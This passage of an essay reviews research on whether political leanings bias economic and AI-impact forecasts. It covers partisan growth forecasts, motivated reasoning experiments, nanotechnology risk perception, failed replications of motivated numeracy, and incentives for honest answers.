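| Economists (Karger and colleagues) | 69 | 0.33 |
| AI experts (Field) | 111 | 0.26 |
| AI researchers (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 4,260 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.33 would mean that politics accounted for about 11% of the variation in forecasts, which is a lot for one crude question about a person's outlook. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 69 economists would have only about a 38% chance of detecting it. Researchers would need about 194 people for an 80% chance, or about 783 if the correlation were 0.1. So if someone ran this test on 69 economists and found nothing, the result would rule out only a fairly strong link.

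Looking at many outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because testing politics against ten unrelated forecasts would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if politics influenced none of them. Researchers would need to choose the main comparison beforehand. Since economists' disagreement is mostly about AI's effects, a good choice would be a forecast that assumes a particular level of AI progress, such as labour-force participation under the rapid scenario.

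A politically lopsided sample makes a difference between left and right even harder to detect. If 35 of the 69 economists were on the left and 34 on the right, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.67 standard deviations. Judging by the spread of the economists' forecasts for 2030, that is about half a percentage point of annual growth. If 62 were on the left and only 7 on the right, the difference would have to be about 1.12 standard deviations, or 0.8 points of growth, for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it. To have that chance of detecting the smaller difference with the same 62-to-7 ratio, they would need about 190 economists. They would need fewer additional economists if they recruited from the less common side.

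## Political leanings in professional economic forecasts

Researchers have tested whether economists' political leanings predict their economic forecasts. They identified those leanings from donations and voter registrations rather than by asking, and compared decades of forecasts with actual outcomes. These studies are the best available guide to what a similar test of AI forecasters might find.

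### Growth forecasts by Republicans and Democrats

The Wall Street Journal regularly surveys economists at banks, consulting firms and universities, and publishes each forecast under the economist's name. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, matched these names to political parties. When a Republican is president, Republican forecasters predict economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters do. That gap is 10–15% of average growth, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025). The researchers could identify the politics of 122 out of more than 300 forecasters, according to an article by Lakdawala (2025).

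Slides for an earlier version, by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), give more detail. The team identified forecasters' parties from voter registration, political jobs and donations, and counted donors as partisan only if more than 80% of their donations went to one party. This left 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans. The table shows their average forecasts of growth two quarters ahead, from 1986 to 2023.

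| President's party | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.60% | 2.64% | 0.0 |
| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% | 0.4 |

Comparing forecasts under both parties' presidents rules out general optimism among Republicans as the explanation, since that would raise their forecasts under Democrats too. The result also doesn't depend on any one president. When Kay and colleagues leave out each presidency in turn (treating Reagan and the first Bush as one), the effect stays between 0.37 and 0.50 points.

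Democratic forecasters are not more optimistic than Republicans under Democratic presidents, as they should be if forecasters were simply favoring their own party. Kay and colleagues think the explanation is tax cuts. They used Google search data to identify when tax cuts were in the news, and found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic at those times. The partisan gap also widens when a party gains control of Congress as well as the White House, which fits with forecasters thinking about which laws will pass. The tax explanation is plausible but incomplete, because someone who believes that tax cuts raise growth should also expect tax rises to lower it. Bill Clinton raised taxes on high earners in 1993, yet on average Republicans were no more pessimistic than Democrats under Democratic presidents.

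The optimism seems to have made Republicans less accurate. Under Republican presidents, their forecasts missed by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 2.8 for Democrats. Kay and colleagues compare forecasters in the same months and adjust for each one's usual accuracy. They find that having one's own party in the White House adds about 0.17 points to the average error, relative to forecasters from the other party, or roughly 5–12% of a typical error. Forecasters of both parties share most of the remaining error, because events such as the 2020 pandemic surprised nearly everyone.

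Even this small penalty may be partly due to luck. All four American recessions between 1986 and 2023 began under Republican presidents, so the more optimistic forecasters in those years were likely to do worse. The data include thousands of forecasts but only a few Republican presidents, and a few more years of steady growth under them might have made the optimists look better.

Kay and colleagues found no partisan effect on forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. For unemployment, they could rule out an effect much bigger than a tenth of a percentage point. To explain the contrast with growth forecasts, they use a model in which forecasters combine noisy data with politically influenced priors. If two forecasters give the same weight w to the same data, they end up (1 − w) times as far apart as they began. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat start one point apart on both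 growth and unemployment. Growth figures are noisy, so both might give the data a weight of 0.6 and end up 0.4 points apart. Unemployment is easier to predict, so they might give the data a weight of 0.95 and end up only 0.05 points apart. The model also fits an exception in the slides. When inflation rose under Joe Biden and became harder to predict, Republicans forecast higher inflation than Democrats did.

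In a 2021 study, Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura found that credit rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, lowered ratings more often if they didn't belong to the president's party. They used voter records to compare analysts from different parties who covered the same company in the same quarter, so the companies' finances can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't by itself show which analysts were right.

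### Politics and published estimates

Forecasters also rely on published research, such as estimates of how people respond to taxes or how many jobs a minimum wage destroys. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, asked whether these estimates vary with the politics of the economists who produce them.

Most economists never declare their politics, so Jelveh and colleagues inferred their views from their writing. They started with 2,471 economists whose politics they knew from donations or signed petitions, and trained a program to find phrases in academic papers that distinguished left from right. The program adjusted for subject matter, since a labour economist will write "minimum wage" whatever their politics. Given one left-wing and one right-wing economist it hadn't seen before, it classified them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

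Jelveh and colleagues then took 237 results from existing reviews of research on questions such as the minimum wage, job training and trade unions. Economists whom the program placed further right tended to report numbers that favoured less government intervention. One example is the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how much people's reported income changes when they keep more of each extra dollar. A standard formula turns it into a recommended top tax rate:

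top tax rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5 × elasticity)

The expected elasticity rises from about 0.20 for the most left-wing authors in this field to 0.44 for the most right-wing, which lowers the recommended rate from 77% to 60%.

This is a large difference for a policymaker, but politics explains little of the variation in estimates. After Jelveh and colleagues put the estimates on a common scale, their model accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The true link could be stronger, because the program often misjudges people's politics. They tried 324 versions of the analysis, and the link ran in the same direction in 93% of them but was statistically significant in only 29%. As a check, they repeated the analysis with numbers that have no obvious political meaning, such as the value of a recreational area, and found no link.

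None of this proves that politics changed the findings, because economists might instead change their politics in response to what they find. Jelveh and colleagues partly addressed this by inferring politics only from the first half of each economist's papers, and the link between politics and findings remained. They couldn't rule out that economists choose methods that suit their existing beliefs. They tentatively favour the explanation that political preferences influence results, perhaps unconsciously.

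### Agreement among leading economists

*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) reports more reassuring results. It examined 80 questions that the University of Chicago's business school had put to a panel from seven top American economics departments. Only 6% of answers contradicted the majority view, and 32 questions drew no contradictions at all. Gordon and Dahl also picked out questions on which free-market economists would be likely to disagree with those more worried about inequality or market failure. On these questions, the panellists did not divide into one camp that consistently gave the free-market answer and another that consistently rejected it.

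The amount of existing research best predicted disagreement. On questions with a large literature, panellists were 25 percentage points less likely to be uncertain and 8 points less likely to reject the majority view than on questions with none. The most divisive statement was a forecast that a new technology, fracking for natural gas, would significantly stimulate American exports of goods. Panellists split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure, and Gordon and Dahl saw no obvious partisan division.

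A 2016 reanalysis of the panel's answers by van Gunten and colleagues found a consistent ideological dimension, and economists' positions along it were related to their party ties. Jelveh and colleagues also found that panellists' inferred politics predicted their answers. Both findings are compatible with broad agreement, because two economists can give the same answer to most questions and still differ in a predictable direction on the rest. Gordon and Dahl's measure also counts uncertainty as compatible with the majority view, which makes agreement look greater than it would on a numerical forecast.

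In 1996 Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed 65 labour economists and 69 specialists in taxation and public spending at leading American universities about their values, their policy positions and their estimates of how the economy works. *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997) reports that the economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values, such as how much they favoured redistribution, than to their estimates. Among labour economists, the typical correlation between values and policy positions was 0.53. Correlations between values and estimates were small on average, though they were statistically significant more often than chance would produce.

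So economists can disagree sharply about policy without their politics having much effect on their estimates. But a survey of 65 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.34 or more, so it would often miss a modest link between values and any one estimate. Many economists were also overconfident. For most questions, a large share of their 95% confidence intervals (the ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value) excluded the group's average estimate.

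The specialists' answers about taxes and growth show why political priors can influence forecasts on this topic. The survey asked how much a major tax reform in 1986 would have raised annual growth had it stayed in force. The median answer was one percentage point, but the middle half of answers ran from 0.2 to 3.0, and 30% of the specialists didn't answer. Experts on tax policy disagreed this much about a law passed ten years earlier, so it isn't surprising that Republican and Democratic forecasters expect different effects from the next tax cut.

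### How economists respond to a name

All these studies compare economists who already differ in many ways. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) instead reports an experiment in which 2,425 economists in 19 countries saw the same 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. For each statement, some participants saw a mainstream name, others the name of someone less mainstream (often further to the left), and others no name.

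Agreement was 0.26 points lower on a five-point scale when a statement was attributed to a less mainstream name rather than a mainstream one. The drop was nearly eight times as large among economists on the far right as among those on the far left. Yet 82% of participants said that people should judge an argument only by its content.

Javdani and Chang conclude that economists are ideologically biased. They argue that if mainstream sources were simply more reliable, economists of all political views should have discounted claims from other sources equally. But honest people can trust different sources, and Gerber and Green's test allows for this. An economist who thinks Marxist economics has a poor record has some reason to be more careful with a Marxist's claim, especially when it is vague and they can't check it.

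Removing the name from a statement lowered agreement by 0.41 points, more than switching to a less mainstream name did. Economists therefore agreed more with a statement attributed to a less mainstream figure than with one attributed to no one, so they seem to have been influenced by authority as well as ideology. The participants were volunteers, with a response rate of very roughly 15%, and they were judging opinions, not making forecasts that could be scored later.

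### Ordinary people's expectations and spending

The general public's economic expectations change much more visibly with the party in power. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, uses American survey data covering 12 presidential elections since 1980. When the presidency changes party, Republicans and Democrats sharply reverse their expectations for the national economy. Their expectations about their own finances and risk of losing a job do not reverse, and household spending hardly changes.

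Steady spending doesn't prove that people disbelieve what they tell pollsters about the economy, though some answers probably are expressive responding. A person may sincerely expect the country to do badly under the other party but still expect to keep their own job, and so have little reason to spend less. The paper explains the steady spending this way.

Based on past behaviour, we would expect polls to show a partisan gap over whether AI will damage the economy, and this gap may have little effect on what people do. A gap over the risk to people's own jobs, like the 4-point one that appeared among American workers in early 2026, is more unusual and gives researchers more reason to check whether members of one party are more exposed to job losses.

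### What carries over to AI

The partisan effect on growth forecasts appeared among professionals who had strong incentives to be accurate and were forecasting a familiar quantity only months ahead. AI forecasters often look decades ahead, and nobody has yet seen an economy with the kind of AI they are asked to imagine. Under Kay and colleagues' model, AI forecasters should therefore rely more on their priors, so politics could affect their forecasts more. Consistent with this, Gordon and Dahl found that economists disagree more when there is little research.

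But weak evidence produces political differences only if people's priors differ politically. American parties have argued about tax cuts for decades, so economists have had time to form partisan views on them. Whether AI will raise growth is a newer question, and the parties have less settled positions on it. The fracking example shows that economists can be deeply divided over a new technology without any obvious partisan split.

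A 0.4-point gap would also be easy to miss in a sample as small as the 69 economists surveyed about AI. Kay and colleagues detected one because they had more than 6,000 forecasts and followed the same people through changes of president. Researchers who repeatedly survey AI experts could copy this design by recording each expert's politics once and tracking how their forecasts change after an election.

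### A low and a high estimate of AI's effect on productivity

A single forecast can't show whether politics influenced it, but breaking it into its assumptions shows where politics could enter. Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is a good example because he built it from a few explicit numbers. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of work that AI would take over or assist by the average saving in cost. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, were exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, and that costs on those tasks would fall by about 14.4%. That gives

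0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's 2024 estimates are roughly ten to twenty times as high as Acemoglu's. They got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by comparing AI with electricity in the 1920s and information technology around the turn of the century, and a median of about 0.68 points by putting larger numbers into a formula like his. The high case below uses illustrative numbers, not theirs, to show how the formula can produce such a result.

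| Assumption | Acemoglu | Illustrative high case | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | × 3.00 |
| Share of those that firms profitably give to AI within ten years | 23% | 50% | × 2.17 |
| Average cost saving on those tasks | 14.4% | 24% | × 1.67 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 7.2% | × 10.9 |

No single assumption in the high case is extreme, but together they raise the result almost elevenfold, to around 0.7 points a year.

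The cost saving is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers can give AI to some workers and not others, then compare their speed and the quality of their work. Acemoglu took his figure from experiments of this kind, which used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Today's systems can do far more, so economists should replace his figure with one from newer experiments, whatever their views on markets. The share of exposed tasks is partly measurable too. Researchers can test AI on samples of real work, though they have to decide what quality is acceptable and predict how much AI will improve.

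The share of tasks that firms will profitably give to AI is harder to estimate. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, a type of AI that interprets images and often needs expensive tailoring to each job. Software that any employee can use from a browser might spread faster. Forecasters can measure prices and current adoption, but the ten-year figure also depends on how quickly managers reorganise work, whether regulators allow the changes, and whether customers and unions accept them. To estimate these factors, forecasters have to rely on their view of institutions.

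Some disagreements concern effects that the formula leaves out. AI could speed up scientific research, which could raise productivity across the economy, and it could create new kinds of work. Acemoglu has warned that some of these could be harmful, such as more manipulative online services, while a more optimistic economist might expect competition to favour useful ones. Researchers can already measure AI's contribution to laboratory work, but whether competition will steer companies towards useful products is largely a judgment about markets and governments.

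People on either political side could make any of these assumptions. Someone might choose a low adoption figure because they think technology companies exaggerate, or because they expect regulation to limit adoption. The low estimate also gives little support to fears of mass unemployment, since it implies that AI will affect less than 5% of work within ten years. A trade unionist who expects machines to replace most office staff and an investor who expects a boom would both need an estimate closer to the high case to support their views.

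To find out whether politics matters here, researchers would need to ask economists for each assumption separately and record their politics independently. If Kay and colleagues' model applies to AI, left-leaning and right-leaning economists should give similar figures for cost savings, where experiments provide good evidence, and differ more over how much work firms will hand to AI.

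## Biased reasoning or different starting beliefs

Republican forecasters' extra optimism about growth under Republican presidents could come from wanting their party to do well, or from a sincere belief about how tax cuts affect growth. Their forecasts would look the same either way. Psychologists can better separate these explanations with experiments, because they decide what each person reads and can sometimes change what that person stands to lose by believing it. They have identified several ways a preference could bias a forecast. Very little of this research concerns AI, and most attempts to reproduce one of its most famous results have failed.

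### Scrutiny of unwelcome findings

In an influential 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They need reasons that would seem good enough to a neutral observer, so what they want mainly influences which memories and objections they look for. In one of her experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's reactions didn't depend on how much they consumed. If the women who consumed a lot had been sceptical because they knew more about caffeine, men who consumed a lot should have been sceptical too.

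Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known political version in 1979. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and gave each of them two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Students on each side thought the study that supported them was better done, even though the researchers had paired each method with each conclusion equally often. Both sides also said the studies had strengthened their original view.

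Other researchers have often found the unequal scrutiny, but the polarisation is harder to reproduce. Lord and his colleagues had asked students how their opinions had changed. In a 2020 paper, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported much larger experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty that measured opinions directly. People on opposite sides mostly moved in the same direction, towards what the evidence suggested. A person can therefore criticise a report about AI and job losses and still raise their forecast a little after reading it.

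### Feelings about risk and benefit

People tend to abandon dangerous technologies that have no benefits, so among the technologies still in use, greater risk should, if anything, go with greater benefit. But people usually judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both judgments on their general feeling about a technology. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, would rate it as both useful and safe.

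They tested this on 54 Australian students, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and mobile phones. Some of the students had only about five seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely more on feeling. The average correlation between an item's perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others.

A second experiment, with 213 American students, tested whether changing their judgment of a technology's risk would also change their judgment of its benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits.

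*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much people changed the judgment that the text did not mention.

| What people read | Judgment not mentioned | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
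| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the original theory. The exception is that learning a technology has few benefits didn't make people think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither the original experiment nor their own gives direct evidence that feelings link judgments of risk and benefit, so people may have reached their answers in another way. For instance, the text about nuclear safety stressed that the government monitors the industry closely, and a reader could reasonably conclude that a well-run industry probably produces something useful.

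The same inverse pattern appears with AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that experts and members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit. If feelings cause this pattern, a person who dislikes AI companies will forecast too little growth and too many disasters. But some groups don't fit the pattern, and a general like or dislike of AI can't explain their views. Young Americans are more likely than older ones to expect both broad economic gains and the loss of jobs they depend on, and many people who fear extinction from AI also think it could bring enormous abundance.

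### Solution aversion

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the remedy proposed for it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, used this to explain why US Republicans are more sceptical about climate change. In one experiment, people read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise this century, along with a remedy that emphasised either government regulation or the free market, and then gave their own estimate of the rise. Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that 55% of Republicans who read about free-market remedies expected at least as much warming as the statement predicted, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the remedy.

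Campbell and Kay also looked for the effect among liberals by asking people how worried Americans should be about violence by intruders. According to *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), liberals were much more concerned when they read that gun control would reduce such violence than when they read that gun control would increase it.

The climate experiment is especially relevant to AI because participants were asked about a forecast. It also has a stronger design than the death-penalty study. Campbell and Kay assigned the remedies at random, so the two groups of Republicans should have started with similar beliefs about the climate, and different priors can't easily explain a 33-point difference. Trust might explain part of it, because a Republican who thinks that advocates of regulation exaggerate has an honest reason to discount a scientific statement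 paired with a call for regulation.

The samples were fairly small, and the researchers called for larger ones. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a paper on an experiment led by Yale law professor Dan Kahan, gives the idea some independent support. His team told some people that engineers might be able to counteract climate change directly, as a supplement to cutting emissions. Learning this reduced the disagreement between people with different cultural values over whether climate science was valid. It also made people slightly more concerned about the climate, although one might have expected a technical fix to reassure them.

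### Wishful thinking

A preference affects a forecast most simply when people think an outcome is more likely because they want it. Supporters of presidential candidates seem to do this. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent examined American elections from 1952 to 1980 and found that about four times as many people expected their own candidate to win as expected him to lose. But people also tend to live and work among others who vote as they do, so a Democrat surrounded by Democrats could reach the same forecast without wishful thinking.

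Laboratory experiments rule out different starting beliefs as an explanation by telling everyone the odds. Researchers tell people how many cards in a pack are marked, then ask them to guess whether the next card will be marked. People guess "marked" more often when a marked card would win them something. In a 2007 review of these experiments, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found a solid effect on such guesses but much weaker evidence that wishes change the probabilities people state. Forecasters who have to give a percentage may therefore be less prone to wishful thinking than people who answer yes or no, as they do in most opinion polls about AI.

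People can sincerely believe their wishful forecasts. In 2012 Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered American football fans $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. Fans whose favourite team was playing were much more likely to pick that team than neutral fans were, even with $50 at stake.

It is often hard to tell what people want to happen with AI. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI presumably doesn't want that. But a critic who has argued for years that AI is overrated would be embarrassed by rapid progress, and a researcher who has warned of disaster may want to be proved right about the danger without wanting the disaster. To test for wishful thinking, researchers would have to ask people separately what they hope for and what they expect.

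### Balanced information about nanotechnology

The closest historical parallel to public opinion about AI may be public opinion about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. For an experiment reported in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) surveyed about 1,850 Americans in December 2006, when over 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about it mostly liked it, and some researchers concluded that others would like it too once they learned more. Kahan's team expected people to divide according to their values instead.

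They measured values on two scales. Individualists want people to look after themselves with little interference, while communitarians give more weight to the group's needs. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, while egalitarians want to reduce them. About 1,500 participants then read only two sentences explaining what nanotechnology is. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as stronger materials, faster computers and new treatments for disease, and one on its risks, such as harm from breathing in particles and invisible devices that could be used for spying. Everyone said whether they expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. The team converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 4, with higher numbers for people who saw more benefit.

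| Group | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
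| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

Average opinion barely changed, but people with different values diverged. Hierarchical individualists became more positive, and communitarians of both kinds became less positive. Liberals were slightly more positive than conservatives among those who read only the definition, and slightly less positive among those who read the full text. The divergence between Republicans and Democrats was too small to distinguish from chance, so a poll that recorded only party would have missed most of the divergence by values.

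The enthusiasm of well-informed people also turned out to be poor evidence of how information affects opinion. Among those who had read only the definition, 81% of people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, which learning about nanotechnology can't have caused. People with individualistic values were more likely to read about new technology and to approve of it. The same could be true of AI, whose regular users are much more hopeful about it than other people.

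The effects were small and the estimates imprecise. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians moved 0.32 points relative to each other. If the four types were about equally common, which is a guess, only about 90 people of each type read the balanced text. If answers also had a standard deviation of 0.9, another guess, the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.03 and 0.61. The team also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make it easier to call a result significant.

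Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, summarise two follow-up experiments. In one, the team attributed the arguments for and against nanotechnology to invented experts, whose values participants could guess. People tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When both sides included experts who seemed to share their values, people with different values tended to converge. In the other experiment, the team varied which uses of nanotechnology the text emphasised. Individualists saw more benefit when it emphasised consumer goods, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. The pattern reversed when it emphasised monitoring pollution.

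Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified food, though they didn't think this was inevitable. Nanotechnology has not become a major partisan issue since. A later experiment, *Contested science*, measured people's beliefs before and after they saw evidence, and found that only about 9% became more extreme about nanotechnology, compared with 12% about climate change. Almost all of those 9% were strongly convinced of nanotechnology's benefits at the start. A laboratory experiment can show that people with different values can divide over a new technology, but whether they do may depend on whether politicians and journalists give them a reason to. Nanotechnology has never received nearly as much political attention as AI gets now.

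### Motivated numeracy

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues reported that people who are good with numbers are more prone to political bias. Many writers have since cited the paper as evidence that clever people use their intelligence to defend their side.

Participants had to interpret a small table of results. In one version, given as an example in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without gun control it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control makes crime worse. The right comparison is between proportions:

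- With gun control, crime rose in 223 / (223 + 75) = 75% of cities
- Without gun control, it rose in 107 / (107 + 21) = 84% of cities

Some participants saw numbers in which crime rose less often where there was gun control. Others saw the same numbers with the labels reversed, which made the opposite answer correct, and others saw them presented as results for a skin cream.

Numerate people did better than others on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed more about what the gun control table showed than the least numerate did.

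Most attempts to reproduce this finding have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that succeeded, using an Australian sample, along with six that failed and three with mixed results. The original researchers objected that many of these teams used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. *Key Insight* (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017), a guest post on Kahan's site, examined whether one of the early failures was a convincing replication.

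To meet these objections, Stagnaro and colleagues gave the same numbers to 2,355 Americans, about twice the original sample. The participants came from a panel that one of the original researchers agreed was representative enough. The study also added four topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the political effect was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among the more numerate.

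Some errors on this task come from stopping too early. People's political bias fell significantly when Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) simplified the problem in *Motivated Numeracy*. Someone who glances at the table and gets the answer they expected has little reason to check it, while someone who gets a surprising answer may look again and notice the proportions. A person can make this error without wanting either answer to be true.

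The failed replications are mildly reassuring about expert forecasters. If the original result had held up, economists and AI researchers would have been among the people most able to argue themselves into forecasts that fit their politics. There is now no strong reason to think their skill with data makes them more biased than other people, though a 9-point effect across the public is consistent with some bias among experts too.

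### Liberals and conservatives compared

A 2019 meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. Each experiment showed people on the left and right information that was identical except for which side it supported. On average, people judged the information more favourably when it supported their own side, with a correlation of 0.245, or about 6% of the variation in their judgments. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

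Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected the same year. They argued that the average depends on which topics researchers chose, so similar averages don't show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased in daily life. They also pointed to other research in which liberals did better on tests of reflective thinking. Their most serious criticism was that most of these experiments hadn't shown that either group was biased, because people with different prior beliefs ought to judge the same information differently.

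The meta-analysis at least gives no reason to be more suspicious of one side's AI forecasts than the other's. Whatever causes the 0.245 effect, it is probably about as strong in optimists on the right as in pessimists on the left.

### Separating bias from honest updating

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand developed this last criticism in a series of papers. In a typical experiment, a Republican rejects a study and the researchers attribute this to party loyalty. But Republicans also hold different factual beliefs from Democrats about guns, taxes and the climate, so comparing the parties can't show whether loyalty or prior beliefs were responsible.

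The political scientist Andrew Little has shown that some biased people respond to evidence exactly as honest people do. Suppose Elena wants a claim about AI to be true, and her wish always doubles the odds she gives it. The evidence alone supports starting odds of 1:1, or 50%, but she says 2:1, or 67%. She then reads a study that should triple anyone's odds. The evidence now supports 3:1, which her wish doubles to 6:1, or 86%. An honest person who began at 67% would also end at 86%. Gerber and Green's test detects people who shrink unwelcome findings, as David did in the earlier example, but it can't detect Elena's bias because it was already in her starting odds.

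The simplest way researchers have tried to get around these problems is to measure people's factual beliefs beforehand and adjust for them. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this with the contingency tables, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and prior beliefs had a separate effect of 6.1 points. Earlier studies by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand also found that political identity still mattered after this adjustment, but that greater reasoning ability increased the influence of people's prior beliefs, not that of their identity. A question or two can't capture everything a person believes about gun control, so some of the remaining 8.1 points may come from unmeasured beliefs.

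Another approach is to compare people's beliefs with the answer that Bayes' rule gives. In a 2017 study, Seth Hill told people how reliable each piece of information was, so that he could calculate how far their beliefs should move. They moved about 73% as far as the rule required. People learned almost perfectly from information that agreed with their existing beliefs and somewhat too little from information that disagreed. This bias is modest, and people on opposite sides still moved closer together as they learned more.

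The economist Michael Thaler found a way to detect bias without measuring people's full priors. He asked Americans factual questions on political topics and had them give guesses they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came at random from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Since people had just said that higher and lower were equally likely, neither message gave them evidence about which source had sent it. Yet they thought a message was about 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it favoured their party. The result depends on people being able to report the true midpoint of their beliefs, which is hard, but differences in priors and in trust can't readily explain it.

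Finally, researchers can change what people want while leaving the evidence alone, as Campbell and Kay did by varying the remedy. This kind of experiment could expose biased reasoning in someone like Elena. If her estimate changes when researchers change only the answer's consequences, something other than evidence is affecting it.

The better-controlled experiments therefore still find political bias, but less of it than the most famous studies suggested. They don't settle whether bias explains the nanotechnology result, because individualists and communitarians may have read the same two paragraphs with different beliefs about how often companies sell unsafe products and how well regulators catch them. Even without bias, someone who thinks companies usually hide hazards could take a report of "concerns" as a sign of something worse, and someone who thinks activists usually exaggerate could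 dismiss it.

### Paying people for accurate answers

All these experiments assume that people say what they believe. Researchers can check for expressive responding by paying people for correct answers. If someone thinks unemployment rose under the other party's president, the money gives them no reason to change their answer.

In a 2015 paper, John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as what had happened to the economy under particular presidents. Small payments for correct answers shrank the partisan gap by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "I don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. In a similar study of economic questions published the same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that payment removed about half of the gap. But when Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar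 later paid people for accuracy, much of the partisan difference remained.

These results make more sense for questions such as whether AI will eliminate a person's own job within five years than for whether AI's risks are "very serious". Nobody can pay people for answering the second question correctly, because it has no correct answer. If the results did apply to it, halving the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would leave 12 points, and an 80% reduction would leave about 5.

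Even then the payment has to wait until the outcome is known. In the meantime researchers can promise a reward based on the Brier score. If a person believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected score gets worse by exactly

(q − p)²

so honesty always pays best. It may not pay much. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 30% chance that unemployment will pass 8% by 2030, but says 60% to make a point about AI companies. This worsens their expected score by 0.30² = 0.09. If the prize is $10 multiplied by one minus the score, making the point costs them 90 cents, four years from now. Plenty of people would pay that.

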